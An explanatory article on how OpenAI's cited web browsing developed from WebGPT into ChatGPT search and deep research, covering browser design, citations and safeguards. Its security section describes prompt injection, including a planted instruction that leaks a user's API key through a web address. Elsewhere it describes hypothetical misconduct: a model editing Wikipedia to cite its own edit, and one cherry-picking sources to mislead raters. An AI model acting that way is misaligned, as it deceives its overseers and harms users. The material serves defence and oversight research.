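# From WebGPT to ChatGPT Search and Deep Research: How Cited Web Browsing Became a Product

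## What cited web browsing is, and the systems from 2021 to 2026

In cited web browsing, a language model answers a question by searching the web, reading some of the pages it finds and writing an answer with links to them. OpenAI published a research prototype called WebGPT in December 2021. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, followed in November 2022 and at first had no web access. ChatGPT gained an experimental browser in 2023, a search feature in 2024 and, in 2025, a tool called deep research, which works for several minutes and returns a long report with citations. The links let readers check an answer. OpenAI's researchers also hoped the links would help people train and supervise AI systems, including systems that know more than their supervisors.

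### Why language models state falsehoods, and what retrieval adds

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. What it learns about the world is spread through its numerical parameters, usually with no record of the source. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation of the text. For facts that thousands of documents repeat, that answer is usually true, but for an obscure fact it may be false and still read fluently. Researchers call a plausible but false statement a *hallucination*. OpenAI's post announcing WebGPT linked this tendency to tasks that need obscure real-world knowledge.

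Training data also stops at some date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that introduced ChatGPT's first browser, describes training data as the only information a language model can learn from. It adds that this data can be out of date and is the same for every application.

Retrieval addresses both problems. When a user asks a question, software fetches documents and puts their text into the model's input, so that the model can copy, condense or combine that text instead of relying on its parameters alone. *Grounding* means basing an answer on documents retrieved for the question. A *citation* is a mark in the answer that links a statement to a source. A model can use a good page without citing it, or cite a page that does not support the statement. Readers have to open the cited page to check whether it supports the statement.

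A model that retrieves web pages can still give false answers, because a page may be wrong or the model may misread it. OpenAI admitted that WebGPT sometimes quoted unreliable sources. In *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*, a news report on the February 2026 update, the technology site The Decoder judged, without giving figures, that web search significantly lowers hallucination rates but does not eliminate them, and that longer texts carry a higher risk of mistakes.

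### Fine-tuning, human feedback and scalable oversight

OpenAI made WebGPT by *fine-tuning* GPT-3, its general language model from 2020. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a broad collection of text and training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it learns a particular task or style. OpenAI first trained WebGPT on demonstrations by people who used the browser to answer questions.

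The next step was *human feedback*, in which developers use people's judgements of a model's outputs as a training signal. Usually people compare two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then steer the first model towards answers the reward model scores highly. The method suits goals such as helpfulness, which nobody can write down as a formula.

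Training a model on human comparisons also depends heavily on the rater. A rater who cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one will sometimes reward the false one, and the model will learn from that reward. OpenAI made WebGPT cite its sources for this reason. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and checking whether a reliable source supports a claim is easier and less ambiguous than establishing from scratch whether it is true.

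Judging a model's answers gets harder as models improve. Few people can grade an answer about the pricing of derivatives, and some future system may produce work that nobody can grade unaided. *Scalable oversight* means methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge alone. Some proposals have one model criticise another's answer, or have two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Citations are a simpler aid, in which the model supplies evidence with its claim for a person to check.

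### From prototype to product, 2021 to 2024

WebGPT used a text-only browser, issuing commands to search, find a phrase in a page or quote a passage. It then wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted. OpenAI trained it on open-ended questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and presented it as a prototype.

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, tools that ChatGPT could use during a conversation. One of the first was a web browser that OpenAI hosted itself. Like WebGPT's browser, it worked in text and searched through Microsoft's Bing. It showed users which sites it had visited and cited its sources in the answer. A small group of users and developers got access first. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, browsing began to reach all paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers in beta on 12 May.

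The beta lasted less than eight weeks. OpenAI switched browsing off on 3 July because it could "occasionally display content in ways we don't want". For example, a user who asked for the full text of a web address might get it. The changelog entry does not mention paywalls, but according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw*, some users had found that the browser could get them past news publications' paywalls. OpenAI tweeted that it wanted to "do right by content owners". Its stated concern was therefore publishers' rights, not false answers. Browsing began to return to Plus users about twelve weeks later, on 27 September, with what OpenAI called "direct links to sources". It left beta on 17 October.

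OpenAI made those links more prominent on 29 March 2024, still only for paying users. *ChatGPT Is Finally Citing Its Sources, With Links, In Its Responses* (Leow, 2024) reproduced the announcement, but its headline overstates the change, since the browser of March 2023 already cited sources. OpenAI claimed only to have made the links more prominent, and said it did so because links add context to answers and make it easier to discover the work of publishers and creators. Leow also pointed to commercial and legal pressure, since Microsoft's Copilot had long shown source links for free and The New York Times had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles.

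In July 2024 OpenAI introduced SearchGPT, a search prototype with a waiting list. When the finished product was released that autumn, Fortune (2024) recalled that reporters had noticed wrong dates for a festival in the prototype's demonstration.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024. In *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), OpenAI said it had brought the best of SearchGPT into ChatGPT. ChatGPT could now search automatically when a question called for it, and users could also start a search manually. A Sources button below the answer opened a sidebar with the references. Plus and Team subscribers and people on the SearchGPT waiting list got access that day. OpenAI extended access to all logged-in users on 16 December and, on 5 February 2025, to people without an account in all regions where ChatGPT is available.

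### Deep research and the changes up to late 2026

Three days before that last step, OpenAI launched deep research. Search gives a short answer with links, while deep research plans a series of searches, changes course as it reads and delivers a report after 5 to 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it ran on a version of o3, a then-unreleased reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). It was first available to subscribers to Pro, a more expensive plan than Plus, with up to 100 queries a month. Plus subscribers got access on 25 February.

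Two changes came within six months of the launch:

- On 24 April 2025 OpenAI added a lightweight version that ran on the smaller model o4-mini and cost less to operate. Plus users could now make 25 queries a month, Pro users 250 and free users 5, and ChatGPT switched to the lightweight version once a user had exhausted the allowance for the full one.
- On 17 July 2025 deep research gained a visual browser, one that works with pages as they appear on a screen, through ChatGPT agent, a mode in which the model carries out tasks on a computer of its own. The original version stayed in the menu beside it.

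OpenAI also revised ordinary search in 2025. From 13 June, it could run several searches automatically for a hard question. OpenAI said in June that users in testing preferred the new version, and on 16 September that search answers contained fewer hallucinations. The changelog has no numbers for either claim.

On 10 February 2026, OpenAI updated deep research so that users could restrict it to websites they trusted or connect it to other apps and data services. They could also edit the research plan before work began and follow its progress. OpenAI listed the ability to interrupt a run among the improvements, although its changelog shows that users had been able to do this since November 2025. On 26 March 2026, the company removed what it called the legacy deep research mode. On 9 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, it added deep research to ChatGPT Work and Codex,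 the parts of its service for longer office and programming tasks, where deep research can produce an editable document with citations.

The model behind deep research is harder to identify at the end of 2026 than it was at the start of the year. OpenAI named GPT-5.2 in a post of 10 February, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Deep Research with New Controls, Connected Apps* (2026) reproduced. Until then, The Decoder reported, the tool had run on o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late November 2026, says only that the tool uses "the latest model by default" and that users can pick an older one. GPT-6 began to reach ChatGPT's ordinary chat on 7 October. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users get a version called Sol, while free users and subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan, get one called Luna. The default for deep research may therefore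 be a GPT-6 model, but the October announcement does not mention deep research.

With GPT-6, ChatGPT can also start answering while the model is still thinking or using tools and add findings later, so a reader may start reading before the search has finished.

OpenAI promises citations more firmly for deep research than for ordinary search. It says every deep research report comes with citations or source links. For ordinary search, the August 2026 version of its help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that answers "may include" citations, that these can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and that users should open a cited source to check that it supports the answer.

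### How far the products descend from WebGPT

In both WebGPT and the later products, a model searches, reads pages and cites what it found. This similarity does not establish that OpenAI reused WebGPT's code or training data. In the plugin post, OpenAI named WebGPT among the past work that motivated the browser, alongside other laboratories' systems such as DeepMind's GopherCite and Google's LaMDA, which is evidence of influence but not of reuse. The underlying models did change. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, while ChatGPT search started on a version of GPT-4o and deep research on a version of o3. OpenAI did not state in any of the three launch posts that it had carried over WebGPT's demonstrations or human comparisons, and it may have either reused them or started afresh.

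### Two justifications for the same links

A company can have two different grounds for putting citations into a model's answers. The *reliability justification* is that they make a product's answers more accurate, more current or easier to check. The *alignment justification* is that they help people train or supervise AI systems to do what those people intend, including systems more capable than they are. ("Alignment" is the field's word for getting AI systems to do what people intend.)

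Citations can serve both purposes because users and paid raters check them the same way, by following a link and comparing the page with the claim. Suppose a model writes that a certain drug reacts badly with grapefruit juice and cites a medicines regulator. A user who opens the page learns whether to avoid the juice. A rater who opens it records a verdict, which becomes training data and slightly changes how the next version of the model behaves. OpenAI gave both reasons in its 2023 plugin post, where it wrote that references let users double-check an answer and that "thorough and interpretable research" by models had "exciting prospects for scalable alignment".

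Evidence that cited browsing makes answers more reliable can be weak evidence that it helps humans supervise models. Researchers test reliability by measuring how often the answers are right and how often the cited pages support them. A developer could raise both numbers by using software to grade the model's answers, without human raters opening any links. This would improve the search product but teach researchers little about human supervision.

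The alignment justification should be tested differently, by measuring whether citations help people judge a model's work more accurately, especially on subjects where the model's knowledge exceeds theirs. Citations have a weakness on such subjects, which OpenAI pointed out in 2021. A sufficiently capable model could cherry-pick sources that people would find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Each citation would then pass the rater's check, but the answer could still mislead.

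## How the model searches and reads the web, and what it is not allowed to do there

WebGPT had to collect evidence before it could write an answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues left the search itself to Microsoft's Bing, which already covered a large number of up-to-date documents. They trained the model to choose a query, open a promising result, read some of it and note what was useful. People are good at using a search engine this way, so the researchers could record them doing it and train the model to copy them.

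### A browser made of text

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the researchers built it a text-only browser. Software stripped each web page down to its main text, replaced images with their written descriptions and converted PDFs to text. It numbered the links and added the destination's domain to any link that led to another site.

Before each action, the model received a written summary of the browser's state. The summary contained the question, the passages the model had quoted so far, its past actions, the title of the current page, the scroll position, the visible text and the number of actions left. The model replied with one command from a fixed list.

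| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click | Follows the link with a given number |
| Find in page | Scrolls to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Quote | Saves a passage as a reference, if the passage appears on the page |
| Scroll up, scroll down | Moves one, two or three steps |
| Top | Returns to the beginning of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
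| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answering phase |
| End: Nonsense, End: Controversial | Stops browsing without an answer |

If the model wrote anything other than a valid command, the software ignored it but still deducted an action from the model's allowance. Otherwise it carried out the command, wrote a new summary and restarted the model with a fresh context (the text a model has available when it produces its output). The summary was therefore the model's only record of pages it had left. The human demonstrators used a graphical version of the same browser. Because they could remember what they had done, the researchers did not show them the list of past actions.

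The model could keep a passage only by quoting it. The software checked the quoted text against the page, ignoring differences in case and spacing, and stored it with the page's title and domain. This check prevented the model from making up quotes, but a quote could still be irrelevant or misleading.

Browsing ended when the model issued an end command, ran out of actions, or reached the maximum total length for its references. The researchers allowed 100 actions in evaluations and varied the limit at random between 20 and 100 during reinforcement learning.

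If the model had saved at least one reference, it moved on to the answering phase. The software showed it only the question and the numbered references, and the model had to write its answer from those. It could not go back to check a page or use a paragraph it had read but not quoted.

The researchers also had to stop the model from looking up ready-made answers. Many of the questions came from Reddit, so they removed all search results and links to Reddit and the question site Quora. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it tested deep research on GAIA, a public benchmark of real-world questions. OpenAI found that the answers had leaked widely online, so it blocked several websites.

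### The crows

The paper illustrates the loop with a Reddit-style question: how can someone train the crows in their neighbourhood to bring gifts? It shows the browser after four actions:

1. The model searched for "how to train crows to bring you gifts".
2. It clicked on a result called "Gifts From Crows", from a blog about birds.
3. It quoted a sentence to the effect that many animals give gifts to their own kind, but only crows and their relatives are known to give them to humans.
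4. It went back to the search results.

At this point the summary contains the saved sentence with its source, the four past actions and the top of the results page. The two visible results are link 0, an article on a pet site about making friends with crows, and link 1, the blog. The model has 96 actions left. The rest of the blog post is no longer in its context, but the list of past actions shows that the model has already visited it.

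The one passage the model has saved supports the question's premise that crows give gifts to people, but it does not cover how to train them. If the model stopped browsing now, it would have to write its advice on training crows from what GPT-3 had already learned, and its only reference would not cover that advice. Clicking on link 0 would be the sensible next step, but the example ends at the prompt for a fifth action.

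Every step is a short written command, so a researcher can read the whole search afterwards. Nakano and colleagues counted this among WebGPT's advantages over GPT-3, whose answers come with no such record. Deep research gives users only a summary of the steps taken and the sources used, shown in a sidebar.

### Deciding when to search

WebGPT could decline a question as nonsense or too controversial, but it could not answer one without browsing for a reference. Most messages to a chatbot need no web search, so OpenAI has ChatGPT search the web only when the model decides to or the user asks. This saves time on easy questions, but when the model wrongly decides that it can answer without searching, the reader gets an out-of-date answer with no sources.

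Developers who build on OpenAI's models can choose between the two arrangements. OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, describes an older interface in which the model always retrieves pages before it replies and a newer one in which it may skip the search. Microsoft's *Web search*, which covers the same tool on Microsoft's cloud service, adds that whether the model searches depends on the developer's configuration as well as the user's prompt.

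When ChatGPT searches the web, it usually rewrites the user's question first. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reading the results, it might send a narrower query about one drug, CHS-114, and a conference. ChatGPT can also use what it remembers about the user to rewrite the question. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for restaurants nearby, the query may include both details. OpenAI does not pass on the user's account information or IP address, but the query can still reveal a lot about the user.

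According to the developer guide as of November 2026, any model with the search tool could run a search, but only reasoning models could open a page or look for a phrase within it. OpenAI recommends a reasoning model for questions that need several sources, because it can refine its searches as it reads. OpenAI still limits how much the model can take in, but the limits are now measured in text rather than actions. Web search has a context of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), even when the model itself can handle more. The tool also has a default limit on the text it returns, which developers can lift for long research tasks.

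Developers can limit the model's search to up to 100 domains, or block up to 100. They can also turn off live access, so that the model searches only cached or indexed pages.

### Planning, backtracking and running code

WebGPT could abandon a page and try another, but the summary in the crows example has no field for a plan, so the model could not write down what it still needed to find out. Deep research, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, plans its searches and backtracks when one fails. It may read hundreds of sources in a run of 5 to 30 minutes. A chart OpenAI published shows that deep research passed more of the company's expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls. OpenAI did the testing itself, but the result is a reason to let the model run so long.

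Deep research can also read files that the user uploads and write programs in Python. It can use Python to analyse data, plot graphs for the report, and calculate answers that no single page contains. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company's account of the tool's risks and safety tests, gives the example of Sweden's share of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics, for which the model has to find the figures and then do the division.

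### A later browser with published commands

The fullest public description of a later OpenAI browser comes with gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. Agarwal (2025), in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, presented them in August 2025 with 123 co-authors. In its guide to the models' message format, OpenAI writes that it trained them with a browser tool and sets out the tool's three commands:

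- `search` takes a query and shows ten results unless the model asks for a different number.
- `open` follows a numbered link, or moves to a given line of a page that is already open.
- `find` locates exact matches of a phrase in a page.

These three commands cover most of what WebGPT's longer list did. The model scrolls by reopening a page at another line. The tool numbers everything it displays, so the model can return to an earlier page by its number and needs no "back" command. To end browsing, the model stops calling the tool and writes its answer, which requires no command either.

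WebGPT's "quote" command is also gone. The gpt-oss models cite a page by its number and a range of lines, and the tool's instructions prohibit quoting more than ten words directly. WebGPT had to choose its evidence before it started writing the answer, whereas a gpt-oss model can add citations as it writes, with every page it has read still in its context.

The model can do this because its context grows as it works. OpenAI tells developers to return the model's earlier reasoning to it with the result of each tool call. The context then includes which pages the model has opened and why, whereas WebGPT received a list of its past actions.

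Both browsers show a link as a number followed by a dagger sign, inside heavy square brackets. WebGPT used special characters of this kind because they are rare in English text and GPT-3's software encoded them predictably. Another team would be unlikely to choose the same notation by chance, so the later tool probably took it from WebGPT.

The published commands also don't fully describe the browsing setup. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's scores for the smaller model with tools, because the original paper disclosed neither the tools nor the harness, the software that runs the tools and returns their results to the model. Mavrin also found that the model calls tools from its training even when the prompt defines none, so it had learned them thoroughly. The search engine behind the browser can also vary. *GPT OSS*, a page from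 the search company You.com, describes the company's own service as the default.

The gpt-oss guide does not show which commands ChatGPT uses. But the search tool that OpenAI sells to developers has the same three actions (search, open a page, find in a page), so the design was not unique to gpt-oss.

### Why the early browsers could only read

WebGPT's browser could send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but it had no command for filling in forms. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model that could use forms might, for example, edit a Wikipedia article and then quote its own edit as a reliable-looking reference. A rater who opened the reference would find the passage there, and the answer would score well. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce the behavior once the model had discovered it.

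The researchers thought the risk from WebGPT itself was very low. It could not directly edit Wikipedia, and it seemed far less capable than it would need to be to gain more access than they had given it. They were more worried about its successors. As models become more capable, they wrote, developers should face a heavier burden of proof that web access is safe, "even at train time". They suggested measures such as tripwire tests to catch early any model that exploits its access. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement of WebGPT that the risks rise with capability and that it was working on internal safeguards. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused tool-using training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

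Even following links can do harm. A browser normally fetches a page with a GET request, while other requests, such as POST, send a site data to store or act on. By convention a GET request should change nothing on the site, but many sites ignore this. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *WebGPT*, part of an early dispute over whether OpenAI should have built the system, a commenter recalled that when web browsers fetched links automatically, users had accidentally logged themselves out, deleted files and banned people.

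OpenAI kept the restriction when it gave ChatGPT a browser in March 2023. The plugin could make only GET requests, a limit that OpenAI said "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain safety risks. The company ruled out "transactional" operations such as submitting a form. It also ran the plugin on a service separate from the rest of its systems.

Some of the plugin's other limits protected websites. The browser identified itself to each site and followed the site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not open. If the model clicked a link to one of those pages, the click failed. OpenAI also capped the rate of requests to avoid overloading sites.

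The read-only rule applied to the browser, not to ChatGPT as a whole. On the same day, OpenAI introduced plugins from companies such as Instacart and OpenTable, and said plugins could take limited actions when a user explicitly asked. Before the launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, misuse the information they received and carry out sophisticated prompt injection.

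### Prompt injection and leaking data through a web address

The user's request and the web pages a model reads both enter its context as text, so the model may obey a sentence planted in a page to look like an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. One defence is to train the model to rank its sources of instruction. OpenAI says that when instructions conflict, its gpt-oss models put system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, and the output of tools such as the browser last.

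OpenAI's system card for deep research distinguishes two kinds of harm that an attacker can cause. The attacker can make the model give a wrong answer, such as recommending a particular product, or extract information that the user wants to keep private. Suppose a programmer includes an API key, a kind of password for an online service, in a question about some code. A planted instruction tells the model to open a web address that ends with the key. The attacker owns the site at that address and can read the key in the site's log.

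The GET rule doesn't prevent this leak, because requesting a page whose address contains the key is enough to reveal it. OpenAI therefore prohibited deep research from navigating to or constructing arbitrary web addresses. This protects the key even if the model tries to follow the planted instruction, because it cannot put the key into an address.

WebGPT had much the same protection because it could only follow existing links, although its makers were concerned about edits to websites. Later tools vary. *Class ResponseFunctionWebSearch.Action*, the reference page for part of OpenAI's Java library, describes the open-page action as opening a specific address from the search results. The gpt-oss browser, however, accepts a full web address from the model, so whoever runs that model has to add the restriction.

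Python code with internet access could also send data anywhere. OpenAI runs deep research's code in an environment with no internet connection, citing cybersecurity and other risks. With gpt-oss, internet access again depends on the host, and OpenAI's description of the Python tool for those models lists it as "UNKNOWN".

OpenAI also trained deep research on new data meant to make it less likely to follow planted instructions, and tested it before and after these measures. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. "Multimodal" tests combine text with other media, such as images.

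| What the planted instruction asked for | Text, before | Text, after | Multimodal, before | Multimodal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a word such as "hacked" | 4.04% | 0.00% | 9.38% | 0.00% |
| Answer with a phrase such as "access granted" | 3.13% | 0.00% | 10.71% | 0.00% |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.50% | 0.51% | 18.52% | 2.63% |
| Recommend or advertise a website | 3.05% | 0.00% | 5.41% | 0.00% |
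| Do an irrelevant translation | 1.51% | 0.00% | 13.51% | 0.00% |

These rates correspond to about 30 successes in 986 text attacks before the measures and 1 in 985 afterwards. For the multimodal attacks, the counts are about 18 in 161 and 1 in 181. That is a large improvement, but an attack that never succeeded in testing could still succeed occasionally. The first text attack failed in all 197 trials after mitigation, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. The uncertainty is much greater for the multimodal attacks, which had between 32 and 39 trials each.

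All five attacks also tried to influence the answer rather than extract private data, so the table doesn't measure how well the ban on arbitrary addresses works.

OpenAI expected some attacks in real use to be more advanced than those in its test and acknowledged that some risk remained. That seems right, because an attacker facing the model, unlike a fixed test set, can keep rewording a planted instruction until one version works.

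Deep research exposes more data to theft now that users can connect it to other apps and data services. A single run can draw on both a company's private documents and web pages written by strangers.

OpenAI presented the option of searching only trusted sites as a way to focus on authoritative sources, but it also leaves attackers fewer places to plant text. Some remain, because strangers can often post on trustworthy sites. In the crows example, the search result excerpt from the harmless bird blog included part of a reader's comment.

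OpenAI also limited deep research's searches for personal information. A person's address, relatives, interests and past activities may be scattered across many sites. Each detail may be fairly harmless alone, but deep research is built to combine sources and could assemble them into a profile. OpenAI had long trained its models to refuse requests for private information such as a home address, even if it is available online. For deep research, it revised its policies, produced new training data and added a blocklist outside the model.

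### From reading pages to acting on them

Agent mode relaxed the read-only rule. When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it already planned to combine the tool with Operator, an agent that could "take real-world action". The visual browser followed in July as part of ChatGPT agent. Unlike a text browser that can only search, open and find, a visual browser accepts clicks and keystrokes, so the model could now fill in the forms that OpenAI had put off limits in 2023.

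By October 2026, ordinary ChatGPT search could also find an available table at a restaurant and, with the user's permission, enter their name and email address in the booking form. Users could give this permission once, give it for all future bookings, or refuse it. If an OpenTable or Yelp reservation needed a credit card, ChatGPT sent the user to OpenTable to finish the booking. It could not change or cancel an existing reservation.

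In the desktop app, ChatGPT can also edit a document or update a shopping cart on websites that support this, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It works on the page the user has open and in the user's signed-in session. Each website decides which tools to offer.

WebGPT could not tamper with Wikipedia because its browser had no command for doing so. With site tools, ChatGPT can change things on a website, so safety depends partly on what the site offers and what the user has allowed. A permission is a weaker barrier than a missing command because a user who lets ChatGPT edit a document wants only some edits, and an attacker may plant an instruction to make an unwanted edit that the permission already covers.

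## How sources are chosen and statements tied to them

The quality of a cited answer depends on whether the system picks trustworthy pages and links each statement to a page that supports it.

### Who decides that a source is trustworthy

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues hired contractors to compare pairs of answers using a detailed procedure. After reading an answer and its references, the contractor rated the trustworthiness of every reference the answer relied on, then marked how well supported each claim was and how relevant it was to the question. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Contractors did not have to research claims themselves, so their trustworthiness ratings strongly affected which claims counted as supported.

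The researchers used little of this detail in training. For most of the project, contractors could skip the trust rating in nine comparisons out of ten, and the model was trained only on the final verdict about which answer was better. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. A contractor's opinion of a source could therefore affect training only through the final verdict. It probably did so fairly often, since unsupported information was the first criterion for that verdict. Still, the researchers wrote that WebGPT did not seem to learn much of the nuance in their rules on sources. They called those rules difficult judgement calls and did not expect everyone to agree with them.

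Bing also filtered the results before the model saw them. Neither safeguard was enough for TruthfulQA, a test of questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers suspected that the Reddit questions used in training had not prepared the model for questions like this, and they suggested training it on deliberately awkward ones.

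When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browser in 2023, it used Microsoft's Bing and wrote that it thereby inherited "substantial work" on the reliability of sources. ChatGPT search, launched in 2024, used third-party search providers and material supplied directly by partner publishers. By October 2026, OpenAI said on its help page that ChatGPT ranks results using "multiple factors" meant to help users find relevant, reliable information, but it did not list the factors. Website owners can make their sites eligible for the results by allowing OpenAI's crawler, but OpenAI does not guarantee them a place.

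OpenAI's search tool may get its results from a different supplier depending on which cloud the developer uses. Microsoft runs the tool on Bing, while Amazon's documentation describes Amazon's own web index as the default. The same model may therefore choose from different pages when it answers the same question.

*Citation Formatting*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build their own citation systems, also includes optional prompt instructions for choosing sources. They tell the model to rely on high-quality domains and ignore less reputable ones unless nothing else is available. More than half of its citations should come from widely recognised authorities, and on a debated topic it should cite a reliable source for each major viewpoint. The instructions also say not to ignore a relevant source because of its low quality, which seems to conflict with the first rule. The model has to resolve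 this conflict and judge which domains are reputable.

Users of OpenAI's deep research can help decide which sources to use by listing sites they trust. They can restrict the research to those sites, or give them priority while still allowing the rest of the web. This works well for a pharmacist who already knows which regulators and journals to list. A newcomer needs more help choosing sources but is less able to write the list.

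### Which sites the systems cite

Wikipedia was the most cited source in the studies that counted citations. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared a system it calls Search GPT with Google's ordinary results and with AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above those results. Search GPT cited at least one source for 97% of queries, with a median of three sources. It cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries, compared with 28% for AI Overviews. Wikipedia appeared in Google's ordinary results for 81% of queries.

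Apart from Wikipedia, Search GPT's most-cited domains were mostly different from those in Google's ordinary results. The study took each system's 100 most-cited domains and measured their overlap by Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of domains on both lists by the number on at least one. Search GPT scored 25% against Google's ordinary results, or about 40 shared domains. Google's two systems scored 68% against each other, or about 81 shared domains. Search GPT drew 27.3% of its sources from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for each Google system.

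*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) pooled citations from several AI search engines. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations. Government websites accounted for 33.0% of those citations (about 8% of the total) and Wikipedia for 15.2% (about 4%), while news outlets barely appeared. The remaining three-quarters of all citations went to other domains, many of which the engines cited only once or twice. Nobody could keep a list of trusted sites that covered them all, so the quality of most citations depends on automatic ranking and the model's judgement.

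*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that OpenAI's models tended to cite more news sources than other companies' models did. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already examined. OpenAI's search models tended to cite outlets that two outside rating systems scored as highly credible and left-leaning in audience or outlook. Between 44% and 59% of their responses linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. That article is a sensible source, but citing it means the models were often repeating a published verdict when they appeared to be checking the claim themselves.

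Even a page on a reputable site may not say what the answer attributes to it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points to growing evidence that citations in AI-generated text often don't support the claims beside them.

### What a citation points to

A WebGPT citation gave the number of a passage the model had stored while browsing. To save space, the model could quote a long passage by giving only its beginning and end.

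Nakano and colleagues give an example in which the model answers a question about why some words are considered "bad". The model had collected five passages, the first three from the same page on Vermont Public Radio's website, but its answer cites only the second and third. A reader checking the answer can go straight to those two passages instead of searching the page.

Citations in ChatGPT search link to a page, which a reader can open or, on a computer, preview by pointing to the citation. The Sources panel lists the cited pages together with "other relevant links", so a page listed there may not be cited in the answer. The link leads to the current version of the page, which may have changed since the model read it, whereas WebGPT kept the passage itself.

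OpenAI's search tool gives developers the answer with a list of annotations, each containing a page's address, its title and two character positions. These positions mark places in the answer, not where the evidence is on the cited page. OpenAI's descriptions of them differ slightly. According to the developer guide, they mark where in the response the model used the source, but a reference page defines the end position as the last character of the citation itself. If the second description is right, developers can use the positions to find the link but not the start of the statement it supports. The prompt that OpenAI recommends in *Citation Formatting* instructs the model to put citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, so a link there might cover one sentence or several.

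The tool can also return a list of every URL the model consulted. OpenAI says this list is often longer than the list of citations, which shows only the most relevant references. A developer can compare the two lists to see which pages the model consulted but did not cite, but not why it left them out.

OpenAI discusses how precise a citation should be in the same guide:

| What the model cites | Advantage | Drawback |
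|---|---|---|
| A whole document | Enough to show where the answer came from | Not very precise |
| A block, such as one paragraph of a contract | Balances simplicity and precision | Does not identify the exact line |
| A range of lines | Shows the exact supporting text | Harder for the model |

OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems. WebGPT's stored passages resembled blocks, except that the model chose where each passage began and ended. The gpt-oss models use the most precise option, a range of lines.

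### What became of WebGPT's brackets

The heavy square brackets that WebGPT's browser put around links still appear in OpenAI's current guide. The recommended prompt tells the model that each source has an identifier in heavy brackets, such as "turn2file1", where the first number counts calls to the tool and the second counts the files a call returned. The guide's examples do not include the dagger signs that separated the parts of a WebGPT link. OpenAI does not mention WebGPT in the guide, but the brackets still label something the model can refer to, as they did in 2021.

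In the guide's citation format, the model writes the word "cite" and the source's identifier between special characters that ordinary text does not use. Software then finds these markers and replaces them with links. OpenAI strongly recommends this format because it closely matches the one its models are trained on. It warns that an unfamiliar format leads to more citation errors, especially when the task is hard or the model can do only limited reasoning.

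OpenAI's hosted web search evidently works similarly. In *Web Search API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a developer complained of receiving a raw marker with the identifier "turn0search0" and no link. The software had failed to convert the marker, exposing the underlying format.

Early versions of ChatGPT often made up titles, authors and links. Citing by identifier makes this much less likely, because the software looks up the address among the pages it has retrieved and the model does not have to generate it. The model can still write an identifier that does not exist, although OpenAI's prompt forbids this. The software can catch the mistake by checking the identifier against its list.

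### Four questions about a citation

Readers tend to treat a citation as a single guarantee. It may answer up to four separate questions:

1. Does the page exist?
2. Does the passage appear on it?
3. Does the passage support the statement?
4. Did the model use the passage to produce the statement, or did it attach the citation afterwards?

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The model answers six days and cites a food-safety agency. The cited page is real and contains the exact passage the model picked out: "Put cooked rice in the fridge within an hour." The citation passes on the first two questions but fails on the third, because the passage doesn't cover how long the rice keeps. It also fails on the fourth, because the model took "six days" from its training and then looked for a passage about rice and fridges.

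The user can discover the third failure by opening the page, but the fourth would be much harder to detect. If the agency's page had also given six days, the answer and the citation would look the same whether the model took the number from the page or from its training data.

WebGPT's software settled the first two questions, since it stored a passage only after finding it on an open page. The contractors judged the third. The design only partly settled the fourth. WebGPT wrote its answer from passages it had already chosen, but it still had everything GPT-3 had learned in training and could have searched for a passage to support an answer it was already likely to give.

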